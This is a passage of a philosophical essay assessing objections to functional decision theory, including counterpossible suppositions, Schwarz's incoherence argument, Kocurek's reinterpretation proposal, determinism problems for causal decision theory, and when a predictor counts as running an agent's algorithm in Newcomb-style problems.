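Bentham's Bulldog also says that academic philosophers have written papers explaining why they reject ideas like FDT. Of the two critics he recommends, Schwarz made his case on his personal blog and William MacAskill on LessWrong. MacAskill (2019) said in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that he was writing partly because academic decision theorists had discussed FDT so little in public.

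## Supposing that a mathematical function had a different output

MacAskill and Schwarz both object that FDT requires an agent to suppose something impossible. When Fiona faces Newcomb's problem, she imagines that her decision function outputs "one box", and then that it outputs "two boxes". A mathematical function has exactly one output for each input, and that output could not have been different. If Fiona's function outputs "one box", it could not have output "two boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. So one of the two scenarios she compares is mathematically impossible.

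Philosophers call a conditional a counterpossible if its "if" clause could not be true. It sounds right to say that if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a working calculator would display 7337, and wrong to say that it would display a picture of a duck. The best-known theory of counterfactual conditionals, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, can't explain the difference. On that theory, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is true in no possible world, every conditional that begins with A holds automatically, including the one about the duck. Fiona needs a theory which implies that if her function output "two boxes", box B would probably be empty, without also implying that it would probably be full.

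Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no such theory and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They first write FDT with an operator called *true*, which would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario in which that sentence is true:

$$FDT^*(P,x)=\arg\max_a\ E\big(U \mid true(FDT(P,x)=a)\big)$$

The right-hand side picks out the act *a* with the highest expected utility on the supposition that the function outputs *a*. An operator for such suppositions would also let one ask how likely one unproved conjecture would be if another were false. It is unclear how to define this operator, so they replace it with the diagram *G*, whose arrows already specify what depends on what. They say that finding a way to infer these arrows from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Pearl has a method for discovering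 causal arrows, but there is no counterpart for logical ones.

They still consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Fiona doesn't need a general theory. She only has to judge how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and taking that into account.

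The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. Before Fiona decides, she doesn't know what her function outputs, just as nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true. But a mathematician who supposes that the conjecture is false wants to know what follows, and if a contradiction follows, she concludes that the conjecture is true. Fiona wants to know what else in the world would be different if her function had a different output, and she can't answer that if her supposition leads to a contradiction.

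### What goes wrong with an impossible supposition

Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from the same mathematical practice. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together, add one, and get a prime larger than the largest. They accept every step of the form "if there were a largest prime, this would be so", up to the contradiction. If Fiona's suppositions work like this, FDT is useless, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

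MacAskill asks us to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he thinks this world would have laws radically unlike ours. Either its mathematics would be different throughout, or every mathematical statement would be true in it, because a contradiction would be easy to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares need a world just like ours except that calculators everywhere display a different number. MacAskill calls their theory a "promissory note" and concludes that FDT's recommendations are indeterminate, even in the cases meant to motivate it, until they explain how to identify such a world.

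Another of Schwarz's objections is that Fiona's revised probabilities would be incoherent. Let *F* be the false sentence "my function outputs 'two boxes' on this input". Let *T* be a conjunction of elementary arithmetical facts from which one can work out the function's real output, so that *T* entails not-*F*. Write *P<sub>F</sub>* for Fiona's probabilities on the supposition that *F* is true. She is certain of what she is supposing:

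$$P_F(F)=1$$

Presumably she is also still certain of elementary arithmetic:

$$P_F(T)=1$$

A statement can't be less probable than something that entails it, so

$$P_F(\text{not-}F)\ \geq\ P_F(T)=1$$

Hence

$$P_F(F)+P_F(\text{not-}F)=2$$

But the probabilities of a statement and its negation have to add up to 1, so *P<sub>F</sub>* is not a probability function. If Fiona gives up the first line, she is no longer supposing *F*. If she gives up the second, she may no longer be sure whether 0 = 1, and then, as Schwarz puts it, "all bets are off". Her remaining option is to deny that probabilities must respect entailment, which means abandoning the classical theory of probability.

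FDT departs from the classical theory before Fiona supposes anything. If her ordinary probabilities are coherent and she is certain of *T*, she must already be certain of not-*F*, so she has nothing left to deliberate about. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to have a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048 with most of its probability on 7336, whereas an agent with classical probabilities who is certain of arithmetic would give 7336 a probability of 1.

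Schwarz has another worry, which would remain even if Fiona's supposition were possible. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently. If I had missed the train this morning, the history of the world before then would have been the same. But "FDT outputs 'two boxes' on this input" concerns every agent, at any time or place, who follows FDT and faces the problem. Schwarz thinks we have no good models for supposing general propositions of this kind, even when they could be true.

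It is also unclear what else would stay the same. Suppose FDT in fact outputs *B* for one problem and *B′* for a different problem. If we suppose that it outputs *A* for the first problem, can we assume that it still outputs *B′* for the other? If we can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of doing something else in an unrelated situation. The calculation for transparent Newcomb similarly assumed that the chance *q* that Fiona takes both boxes when box B is empty was the same whether she imagined taking one box or two on seeing it full. The assumption makes little difference there, since *q* never affects the total by more than $990. In a problem where the other output has larger stakes, it could determine which act FDT recommends.

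### Joyce's representation theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT. They base this on Joyce's remark that causal and evidential theories agree about how to value prospects and differ only about the epistemic perspective from which the agent should evaluate her acts. They argue that FDT just supplies another perspective, from which Fiona's scenarios must satisfy logical constraints as well as causal ones.

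Schwarz replies that Joyce placed some limits on the perspective. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities are coherent when she supposes an act, and FDT violates this condition if the derivation above is correct. FDT also violates the requirement that she be certain, within the supposition, of performing the act. In the earlier blackmail example, on the supposition that Fiona's function outputs "refuse", the probability that she actually refuses is only 0.0009. Schwarz points out that both conditions appear at the very start of the theorem's statement.

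One could try to repair the argument by treating the function's outputs as the things Fiona chooses. If we suppose that her function outputs "refuse", then it is certain to output "refuse" whether or not a letter arrives. This would resolve the blackmail case, but Joyce's theorem would still require coherence. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't claim the theorem until they answer the derivation.

### Attempts to make sense of it

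Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at MIRI, offered a partial answer in comments on a draft of MacAskill's critique. Researchers at MIRI had developed a method called logical induction for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted. It works roughly like a betting market in which prices improve with more computation. At any stage, a user can be certain of some facts without being certain of everything they entail. Demski regards logical induction as a substantial reply to the claim that no suitable probabilities exist, because its probabilities have many of the virtues of ordinary ones.

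Demski does not think logical induction gives FDT the conditionals it needs. He says it has so far yielded only a way of conditioning on logical statements, as a follower of EDT conditions on acts. An agent who uses this method behaves more like a follower of FDT in some problems, but not in general. If she works out what she will do, she also has to condition on statements she knows to be false. Demski considers the problem of specifying what would be true if a function had a different output so grave that it would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can.

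Another approach uses proofs instead of probabilities. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) discusses one decision theory based on diagrams and one based on a search for proofs. Demski mentions a later proof-based model, modal UDT. The agent is a program that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that if it performs some act, that outcome follows. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. These conditionals are weak, since "if I do this, I get a million dollars" counts as true of any act the program does not perform. This is Schwarz's problem that everything follows from a falsehood, but it does no harm here. The program performs the act as soon as it finds the proof, which makes the "if" clause true, so the program gets the outcome if its mathematics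 is sound.

Soares defended a similar picture of choice in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes him as claiming that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, we program an agent to search for the best act so that her doing anything worse would contradict the way she works. We should therefore expect the options she rejects to turn out to be impossible.

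Modal UDT shows that a deterministic agent can choose sensibly by reasoning about her own output. But Demski presents it as a toy model and thinks calling it a version of FDT is awkward, since it does not use the diagrams that define FDT. It also gives no useful account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because every conditional about a rejected act counts as true. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, want Fiona to compare her options by what would happen if she took each one.

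Philosophers have theories that distinguish true counterpossibles from false ones, and Kocurek describes the main kinds in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). The most familiar adds impossible worlds to Stalnaker and Lewis's possible ones. An impossible world can contain one contradiction without containing all of them, so in some impossible worlds 6288 + 1048 is 7337 and calculators show 7337, but there are no round squares. Other theories extend causal diagrams to include facts that could not have been otherwise, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares do with *G*. Impossible worlds deal with the objection that everything follows, but MacAskill's question remains, since someone still has to say which impossible worlds are most like ours.

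### Supposing that one were a different agent

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares chose such a difficult supposition. Fiona could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This could be true, since there are possible agents who choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz does not see why that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Fiona is certain she follows FDT, and they hold this fixed in every scenario she considers. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason, but they don't give one.

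Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, makes this suggestion more precise. The phrase "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as "the president". If we ask what would have happened if the president had been a woman, we may mean the man now in office or whoever would have held the office. Yudkowsky and Soares use "my algorithm" to name the function the agent actually computes, which could not have had a different output. Kocurek suggests using it for whatever function the agent computes in the scenario under consideration. "My algorithm outputs 'two boxes'" could then have been true, because the agent could have had a different algorithm.

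Given some modest assumptions, the readings are equivalent only if the agent satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. She must be certain that she would still be computing the same function even if "her algorithm" had a different output. Most people don't meet this condition, because they have little access to how they make decisions. Kocurek suggests a few exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or from invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. A program that can read its own source code might also qualify, and Soares and Fallenstein had such agents in mind when they began this work. For everyone else, Kocurek thinks, the problem of counterpossibles doesn't arise.

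Schwarz argues that his reading gives the verdicts that defenders of FDT want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. If Fiona had had a two-boxing algorithm, or had been, in his phrase, the kind of agent who two-boxes, a predictor who studied her would have noticed and left box B empty. For this to work, she has to suppose that she was different before the predictor studied her. If she supposes that she changed a moment ago, the prediction stays the same, and she will reason like a follower of CDT.

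Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea. They describe a variant of FDT, called FDT′, in which the agent goes through a list of other functions, asks how she would fare if she implemented each one, and imitates the best. They reject it because the predictor is predicting the function she actually has. To evaluate another function, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts hers treats it as if it behaved like the other one, so she would still need counterpossibles. They seem to overlook predictors that learn about the agent by observing her, since such a predictor would have observed someone different if she had been different.

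Their objection has more force when nothing connects the two parties. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. Suppose Fiona plays the prisoner's dilemma with an alien who also follows FDT. MIRI explains that under FDT, agents who know this about each other should cooperate, because they are running the same procedure. But if Fiona had been the kind of agent who defects, the alien would presumably still have cooperated, since her character has no influence on his. By Schwarz's method she would then get $1,001,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 for cooperating. She could avoid this result by supposing that the alien would have been different too, but that would need an explanation. Kocurek does not test his reading on a case like this. So Schwarz's alternative works for many predictors and probably for twins with a shared origin, but it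 gives up the idea that two systems can depend on the same function without any causal link. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated that idea with calculators.

Some artificial agents may need counterpossibles, so Kocurek's argument does not depend on avoiding them. He thinks the incoherence Schwarz found comes from confusing two uses of "not". When a theorist says the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, she is using "not" in the ordinary way. An agent who supposes something impossible may be using it differently within her supposition. If Fiona gives probability 1 to a sentence and also to what she calls its negation, the theorist can describe this without contradiction. In the theorist's sense of "not", the probability that the sentence is both true and not true is still zero. If the "not" in "not-*F*" is Fiona's, the two probabilities in the derivation above no longer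 have to add up to 1.

On this approach, to suppose something impossible is to reinterpret the words that state it. We do something like this when we say that if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets. To test a counterpossible, the agent considers ways of interpreting her words, each paired with a way the world might be. She finds the pairs that make the "if" clause true and checks whether they make the rest true as well. Kocurek admits that this is not a complete theory. He says that the problem in a sense remains, because which interpretations are reasonable depends on context. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which logical diagrams work best for them.

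Kocurek's method answers the charge of incoherence better than it answers MacAskill's objection. Calling Pluto a planet does not move anything in the solar system. Similarly, if Fiona merely reinterprets the words "my function outputs 'two boxes'", she has no reason to imagine a different amount of money in box B. The method lets her consider worlds where the box is empty, but she still needs a reason to choose those worlds over ones where only her words have changed. Kocurek concludes that the problem is solvable but that how best to solve it remains open. He is a causal decision theorist and grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of discussion.

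### Whether CDT has the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theorists also rely on impossible scenarios. They describe Carl, a follower of CDT who has taken both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and received $1,000. Carl says that if he had taken one box, he would have received nothing. He is imagining that the perfect predictor got his choice wrong, while Fiona imagines having seen something other than what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that both consider impossibilities, but only Fiona gets rich by doing so.

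Schwarz denies this, since Carl can imagine his function's output changing along with his act. He adds that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly don't require impossible suppositions, and that even Pearl's plausibly doesn't. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, Carl is only imagining an unlikely mistake. If she is perfect, he is imagining a mistake that the story rules out, but that doesn't contradict arithmetic. The mistake is mathematically impossible only if Carl and the predictor would still have been computing the function they actually compute, which causal decision theorists don't have to accept.

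Demski once argued more generally that CDT faces the same difficulty. Physics is mathematics, he said, so asking what would happen if a physical event went differently is asking what would happen if mathematics were different. Another commenter replied that one can describe a physical system by a state and a rule for how it changes, then alter the state at some moment and apply the rule from there. This may violate a law of nature at the moment of the change, but what follows is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, saying that "physics is math" was not enough.

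He had other arguments that this reply does not affect. Every theory has to deal with agents who are uncertain about mathematics. And a robot that keeps meeting an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. If so, ordinary methods for discovering causes could lead it to draw something like FDT's arrows by accident. This is a reason to think CDT is incomplete for some machines, though it does not show that Carl's scenarios are impossible.

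The charge has more force if the laws of nature are deterministic. In that case the distant past and the laws together determine what Carl does, and he can affect neither. Under CDT, he should hold fixed whatever he cannot affect. But if he holds both fixed, he can consistently imagine only the act he will actually perform. Schwarz himself sets out this problem in a blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. According to *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024), the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if Carl had chosen differently, either a law would have been violated or the distant past would have been different.

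Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turned this difficulty into a proof, using two cases adapted from Ahmed. Let *D* be a deterministic theory of physics that the agent thinks more likely true than false. In the first case, she wins a bet if she raises her hand and *D* is true, or if she keeps it down and *D* is false, so she should obviously raise it. In the second case, she slightly prefers to keep her hand down, but she would very much like *H* to be true, where *H* is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with *D*, entails that she raises her hand. She can't affect the year 1900, so a causal decision theorist should tell her to keep her hand down, just as he tells her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

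Elga shows that no theory of a very broad kind can give both answers. These are theories on which the value of an act is its expected value on the supposition that one performs it, where supposing the act leaves the agent with coherent probabilities. EDT is one of them, and so are the main versions of CDT. The agent's probabilities on each supposition look like this:

| Supposition | *H* and *D* | *H*, not *D* | *D*, not *H* | neither |
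|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand raised | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| hand down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros are there because if *D* is true, *H* is true exactly when she raises her hand. She will bet on *D* only if winning is more likely with her hand raised than with it down, so *a* must be greater than *d* + *f*. In the other case, she will keep her hand down however much she cares about *H* only if supposing that she keeps it down doesn't make *H* less likely, so *a* + *b* must be at most *d*. These conditions can't both hold, because the first makes *a* greater than *d* and the second makes it no greater than *d*.

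Elga also proves a result closer to the complaint against FDT. Say the agent tries to keep the same opinions about both the laws and the past whichever act she supposes. Then *a* = *e* and *a* + *b* = *d*. Since *d* + *e* + *f* = 1, we get 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, so *a* can't be more than one half. But *a* is now her probability for *D*, which is more than one half. She therefore can't coherently hold fixed everything outside her control. This conflict has the same form as the one Schwarz finds in FDT, where Fiona can't suppose a different output while remaining certain of arithmetic.

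Causal decision theorists can respond to the proof in several ways without supposing a mathematical impossibility. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. She holds that an agent's probabilities change during deliberation, because as the agent becomes more confident that she will do something, she also becomes more confident that the laws predict it.

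Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken who is 75% confident that a good predictor expects her to stay there. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expects the woman to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expects her to go there. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so the woman stays, and becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and a guaranteed $5 is waiting in Secaucus. Now she goes, because going pays $5 more whatever he predicted, and on the way she becomes surer that he foresaw it. She began both problems with the same probabilities but acted on different ones. Elga's proof shows only that she couldn't make both choices with the same probabilities at the moment of acting. Fusco adds that if the agent faces both of Elga's bets at once,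 she has a new problem with combined payoffs, and keeping her hand down is no longer necessarily better in every case.

Others change how the agent weighs her options. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) exclude from the calculation any combination of acts and circumstances that conflicts with the laws. Boris Kment proposes in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* that the agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts her decision doesn't affect. According to Fusco, Joyce holds that if *D* is true the agent has no real decision to make, since the laws rule out one of her options, though she doesn't know which. He thinks she may therefore ignore the possibility that *D* is true when she chooses.

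Yudkowsky and Soares are right that CDT has trouble saying what would be the case if a deterministic agent acted differently. But a world in which a law fails, or in which the past was slightly different, is possible, unlike a world in which a mathematical function has a different output. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, J. Dmitri Gallow argues that some of the hard cases for CDT are really problems for our theories of supposition. A functional decision theorist could say the same about the hard cases for FDT. Still, causal decision theorists can choose from several worked-out theories of supposition, though each has drawbacks under determinism, whereas Fiona still has to be given the diagram she reasons with.

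## When a predictor counts as running your algorithm

Even if Fiona had a sound way to suppose that her decision function output "two boxes", she would still have to work out what else would be different. If the predictor's forecast depends on her function, box B would probably be empty. If it doesn't, the box's contents would be the same, and she should take both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow subjunctive dependence between systems that don't literally compute the same function. They acknowledge that Newcomb's predictor has only an accurate mental representation of the agent's function. If this representation has flaws, or if the agent acts partly at random, they say the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". They take no position on what computations are. They assume only that Fiona, their example of an agent who follows functional decision theory, imagines changes in everything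 that depends on her function and in nothing else.

There may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. If they compute slightly different functions, it is unclear whether one's output would change if the other's did. A predictor can also make good forecasts without computing anything like the agent's function, for instance by looking up her nationality.

### Whether two machines compute the same function

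In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country. The two are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

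MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is "really" running. There are only two physical processes and the ways people read the displays. He says the same about Fiona and a predictor who simulates her. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how its outputs are read. Under functional decision theory, she should take one box if it runs her algorithm and two if it doesn't.

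Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the systems only need to be isomorphic, meaning that their states and outputs can be paired so that the two run in parallel. The calculators are isomorphic whatever the minus sign means. If Fiona's simulation answers in French, she can compare a scenario in which she outputs "one box" and it outputs "une boîte" with one in which she outputs "two boxes" and it outputs "deux boîtes". She can ignore how she and the simulation differ in weight, speed and power consumption because these differences don't affect what is in box B.

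This seems a good answer to the calculator example. If addition worked differently and our calculator displayed 7337, the foreign one would display −7337, and we can say so without knowing how people abroad read a minus sign. Knowing that the two systems are isomorphic isn't enough for Fiona, because a machine that always printed the opposite of her choice would also be isomorphic to her. She also has to know which of its outputs corresponds to which of hers, but she can learn this from how the machine works, without deciding what its symbols mean.

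MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states in the right way. One system may have many such mappings, and so may run many algorithms at once. Suppose the physical process underlying some part of the US economy were isomorphic to FDT's algorithm. When Fiona imagined the algorithm giving a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy. This would probably change how good the imagined world was, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice of boxes. Armstrong's answer does not help, because he lets Fiona ignore only what makes no difference to the outcome, and she may care about the economy. Demski agrees that a satisfying account should not have this consequence, and he considers it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

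### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers of mind were arguing about such mappings long before anyone proposed FDT. Many held that having a mind consists in running the right kind of program. Hilary Putnam, who had once defended such a view, argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock for four minutes. The rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, so we can number its conditions in the four minutes 1 to 4. If "A" means "in condition 1 or 3" and "B" means "in condition 2 or 4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. Putnam used this method to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every program of this general type that takes no inputs. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor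 WordStar under some description of its molecules. He concluded that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, which is close to what MacAskill says about the calculators.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. He argued that a system implements a program only if it would also have moved to the right state after starting in a different one. But he found that even a rock could meet this condition if it contained parts that worked as a clock and a dial. He therefore added that the states of a serious computation have parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Those physical parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A rock almost certainly does not meet this standard for a word processor.

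A reader of the post by Bentham's Bulldog used Chalmers's account to argue that there are facts about which algorithm a system runs, and that MacAskill's calculators run the same one with different labels. The account also makes the economy example very improbable, because some part of the economy would need components that matched those of Fiona's reasoning and interacted in the same way, including in circumstances that never arise. If such an economy existed, a functional decision theorist could say it is no stranger than the alien calculator, which also matches ours without any signal between them.

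But on Chalmers's account, a system that implements a complicated computation also implements simpler ones, which we find by ignoring some of the detail. Fiona's function, described in full, takes all her probabilities and observations as inputs, and probably nobody else computes it on those inputs. Described very coarsely, it turns an input into one of two outputs, as a thermostat does. FDT needs a description detailed enough to exclude thermostats and loose enough to include the predictor's model. Chalmers's account does not help Fiona choose one, because all of these descriptions are true of her. So Chalmers has a good answer to Putnam and Searle, but MacAskill's objection requires only the weaker claim that a system runs many algorithms at once.

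Demski says he needs facts about computation for other reasons too. He thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations occur in it, and that someone who denies there are facts about this can't hold a computational theory of mind. This is a fair reply to a critic who holds such a theory, but FDT requires more than the theory does. If suffering consists in running a certain computation, it doesn't matter how many others the organism runs at the same time. Fiona, however, has to single out one function, because each further function would add to what she must imagine changing.

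Demski also suggests that the dependencies could be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. Two agents could then draw different diagrams without either having missed a fact. He admits that this adds to the indeterminacy and that this is a drawback.

### Twins who are almost the same

Fiona deliberates about what her function outputs on her own inputs. A twin in a room with different wallpaper has different inputs, so even a perfect twin does not strictly fit the case that Yudkowsky and Soares define, and ordinary people fit it much less well. Fiona needs to know whether the twin's output would change with hers when their functions or inputs are only similar.

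Bentham's Bulldog argues that the question of when a predictor counts as running your algorithm has no answer. He asks whether changing his own algorithm would change his brother's, or that of an almost exact copy of him. The same question arises for Newcomb's predictor, who presumably doesn't run an exact simulation of the agent. If her algorithm differs at all from the agent's, he says, there is no fact about what it would output in the mathematically impossible world where the agent's output was different. FDT would then give no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem.

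He considers two ways out. The first is for Fiona to ask how much money she would expect to get if she *learned* that her algorithm outputs "one box", and likewise for "two boxes". But this is a version of EDT in which the agent does not update on what she has observed, and it has the problem that FDT was meant to solve. Suppose that a gene makes people much more likely to take two boxes, and that the predictor looks only at whether Fiona has the gene. If Fiona learned that her algorithm outputs "one box", she would become more confident that she lacks the gene and that box B is full. So she would take one box, although her decision has no influence on the gene. By the same reasoning, she would refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion case.

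Fiona might instead apply the method only to other algorithms, which would exclude cancer. Bentham's Bulldog replies by adding an algorithm to the story that checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. If Fiona learned that her own algorithm outputs "refrain", she would expect that this other algorithm had not damaged her health, so she would again refrain from smoking.

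He concludes that FDT needs a way to measure how similar two algorithms are. This measure can't depend on how well their outputs correlate or on irrelevant features, such as whether two people make similar jokes, and he can't see what else it could depend on.

His second example is less damaging than he thinks. Its algorithm takes the lesion as input and would run the same way whatever Fiona's function output, so unlike a predictor, it does not model her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore exclude it by counting only algorithms that compute or represent her function. They would still have to say what it takes to represent a function, and a crude model of Fiona may fit many slightly different functions equally well.

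In some cases one can also separate dependence from correlation. Suppose an engineer copies Fiona's program, but the copy has a fault. With probability *r* it outputs whatever her function outputs, and the rest of the time a random device chooses for it, cooperating with probability *c*. If Fiona plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma against this copy, her options are worth:

Cooperate: $1,000,000 × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*]

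Defect: $1,000,000 × (1 − *r*) × *c* + $1,000

The random device adds the same amount to both choices, so Fiona should cooperate if *r* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or *r* is above 0.1%. With stakes like these, she doesn't need a precise measure of similarity. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the 99% accurate predictor in much the same way, as someone whose forecast matches the function's output unless an independent error occurs.

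The engineer knows *r* because she knows how the fault works. For Fiona and her brother, nobody knows what *r* would measure. They may choose alike because they reason alike, or because they grew up in the same house and acquired the same habits. FDT treats these explanations differently, but its defenders have not said how to distinguish reasoning from habit. Bentham's Bulldog rejects two proposals and then asks what else there could be, which does not prove that no measure could work. But he is right that the missing measure affects almost every case, because real predictors are much more like the brother than like the faulty copy.

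### A duplicate who chooses differently

Bentham's Bulldog raises another puzzle. Suppose Fiona plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her until now, and this duplicate defects. Fiona should then defect too, since cooperating would earn her nothing. But if she defects, the two choose alike, so they are running the same algorithm and FDT favours cooperating. If she cooperates, they choose differently, so they must be running different algorithms and she should defect.

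One might object that if Fiona reacts to her duplicate's choice, the two aren't running the same algorithm. He therefore stipulates that she doesn't base her decision on the duplicate's, and asks what she has most *objective* reason to do, given all the facts.

The puzzle arises because Fiona's choice seems to determine whether she and the duplicate compute the same function. In one sense it does, since two people who give different outputs on the same input can't be computing the same function. But if both are deterministic and in the same state, they can't choose differently in the same situation, so Fiona should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate. Her duplicate will then have cooperated too, contrary to the story. If chance can make them choose differently, the duplicate is like the faulty copy, and Fiona should cooperate unless *r* is tiny.

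A functional decision theorist who takes this way out can't count two agents as computing the same function just because they make the same choices. She has to be able to tell from how the agents work whether the functions match, before she knows what either of them will do, and that again requires an account of physical computation.

### Predictors who know where you come from

MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't need to know how Fiona reasons. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, the predictor could look only at nationality. The predictor could also go by Fiona's past behaviour, or paint a box in Fiona's favourite colour, knowing that Fiona will struggle not to pick it. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate either. With the usual payoffs, a follower of EDT takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

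MacAskill argues that most possible predictors neither run the agent's algorithm nor represent it, so on the most natural reading of FDT their predictions are only statistically correlated with her choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the formal reason this matters, which is that FDT behaves just like CDT when the agent's act is the only variable that depends on her decision function. An FDT agent would therefore take both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for developing FDT.

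This argument doesn't show that the prediction is independent of Fiona's algorithm, because a prediction can depend on an algorithm that the predictor doesn't run. A scribe who copies down what a calculator displays does no arithmetic, yet what she writes depends on the sum. The same may be true of a predictor who relies on Fiona's record. If Fiona has faced Newcomb's problem before, her earlier choices were outputs of her decision function on nearly the same input. If that function output "two boxes" now, it would presumably have done so then, and the record would be different. So FDT may well favour one-boxing against this predictor, though the problem of similar inputs remains because the earlier input was not exactly the same.

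Nationality is another matter, since no output of Fiona's decision function made her Scottish or English. Armstrong's reply is that two-boxing is obviously correct here, because her nationality has settled what is in the box. The payoffs support him:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish, so box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English, so box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

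If Fiona knows her nationality, even EDT favours taking both boxes, because she already has all the evidence about box B that her choice could give her. FDT and EDT give different answers only if she doesn't know the fact the predictor uses. The problem then has the same structure as the smoking lesion, where Yudkowsky and Soares already accept CDT's answer.

MacAskill anticipates this reply, which he credits to Demski, and says that it costs FDT much of its motivation. In his view, the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was simulating anyone or using some other method. He is right about one common argument, which is that one-boxers end up richer. Suppose there are equal numbers of Scots and English people, and that 90% of Scots and 10% of English people take one box. Then 90% of one-boxers are Scottish, and they average

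0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Only 10% of two-boxers are Scottish, and they average

0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxers are far richer on average, but everyone in both countries would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. A functional decision theorist who accepts Armstrong's reply therefore can't argue for one-boxing just by comparing average winnings. She also has to argue that the winnings depend on the agent's decision function, and causal decision theorists deny that this kind of dependence should guide choice.

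### Whether a weak dependence remains

Demski's position is less definite than Armstrong's. He distinguishes *evidential* Newcomb problems, in which the agent's act is evidence about what is in the box, from *functional* ones, in which the prediction depends on her decision function. Transparent Newcomb is functional but not evidential, because she can already see the money. He thinks some problems are evidential but not functional, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would want to take both boxes in those.

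But Demski doubts that the nationality problem is clearly one of them, since there is presumably some reason Scots and English people choose differently. In his example, Fiona is among the 10% of Scots who read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale has something to do with why she takes two boxes. When she supposes that she takes one box, she should perhaps suppose that the other readers do too. Scots as a group would then behave slightly differently, and the predictor's rule about Scots might change. Demski adds that a shift of 10% may be too small to affect the prediction.

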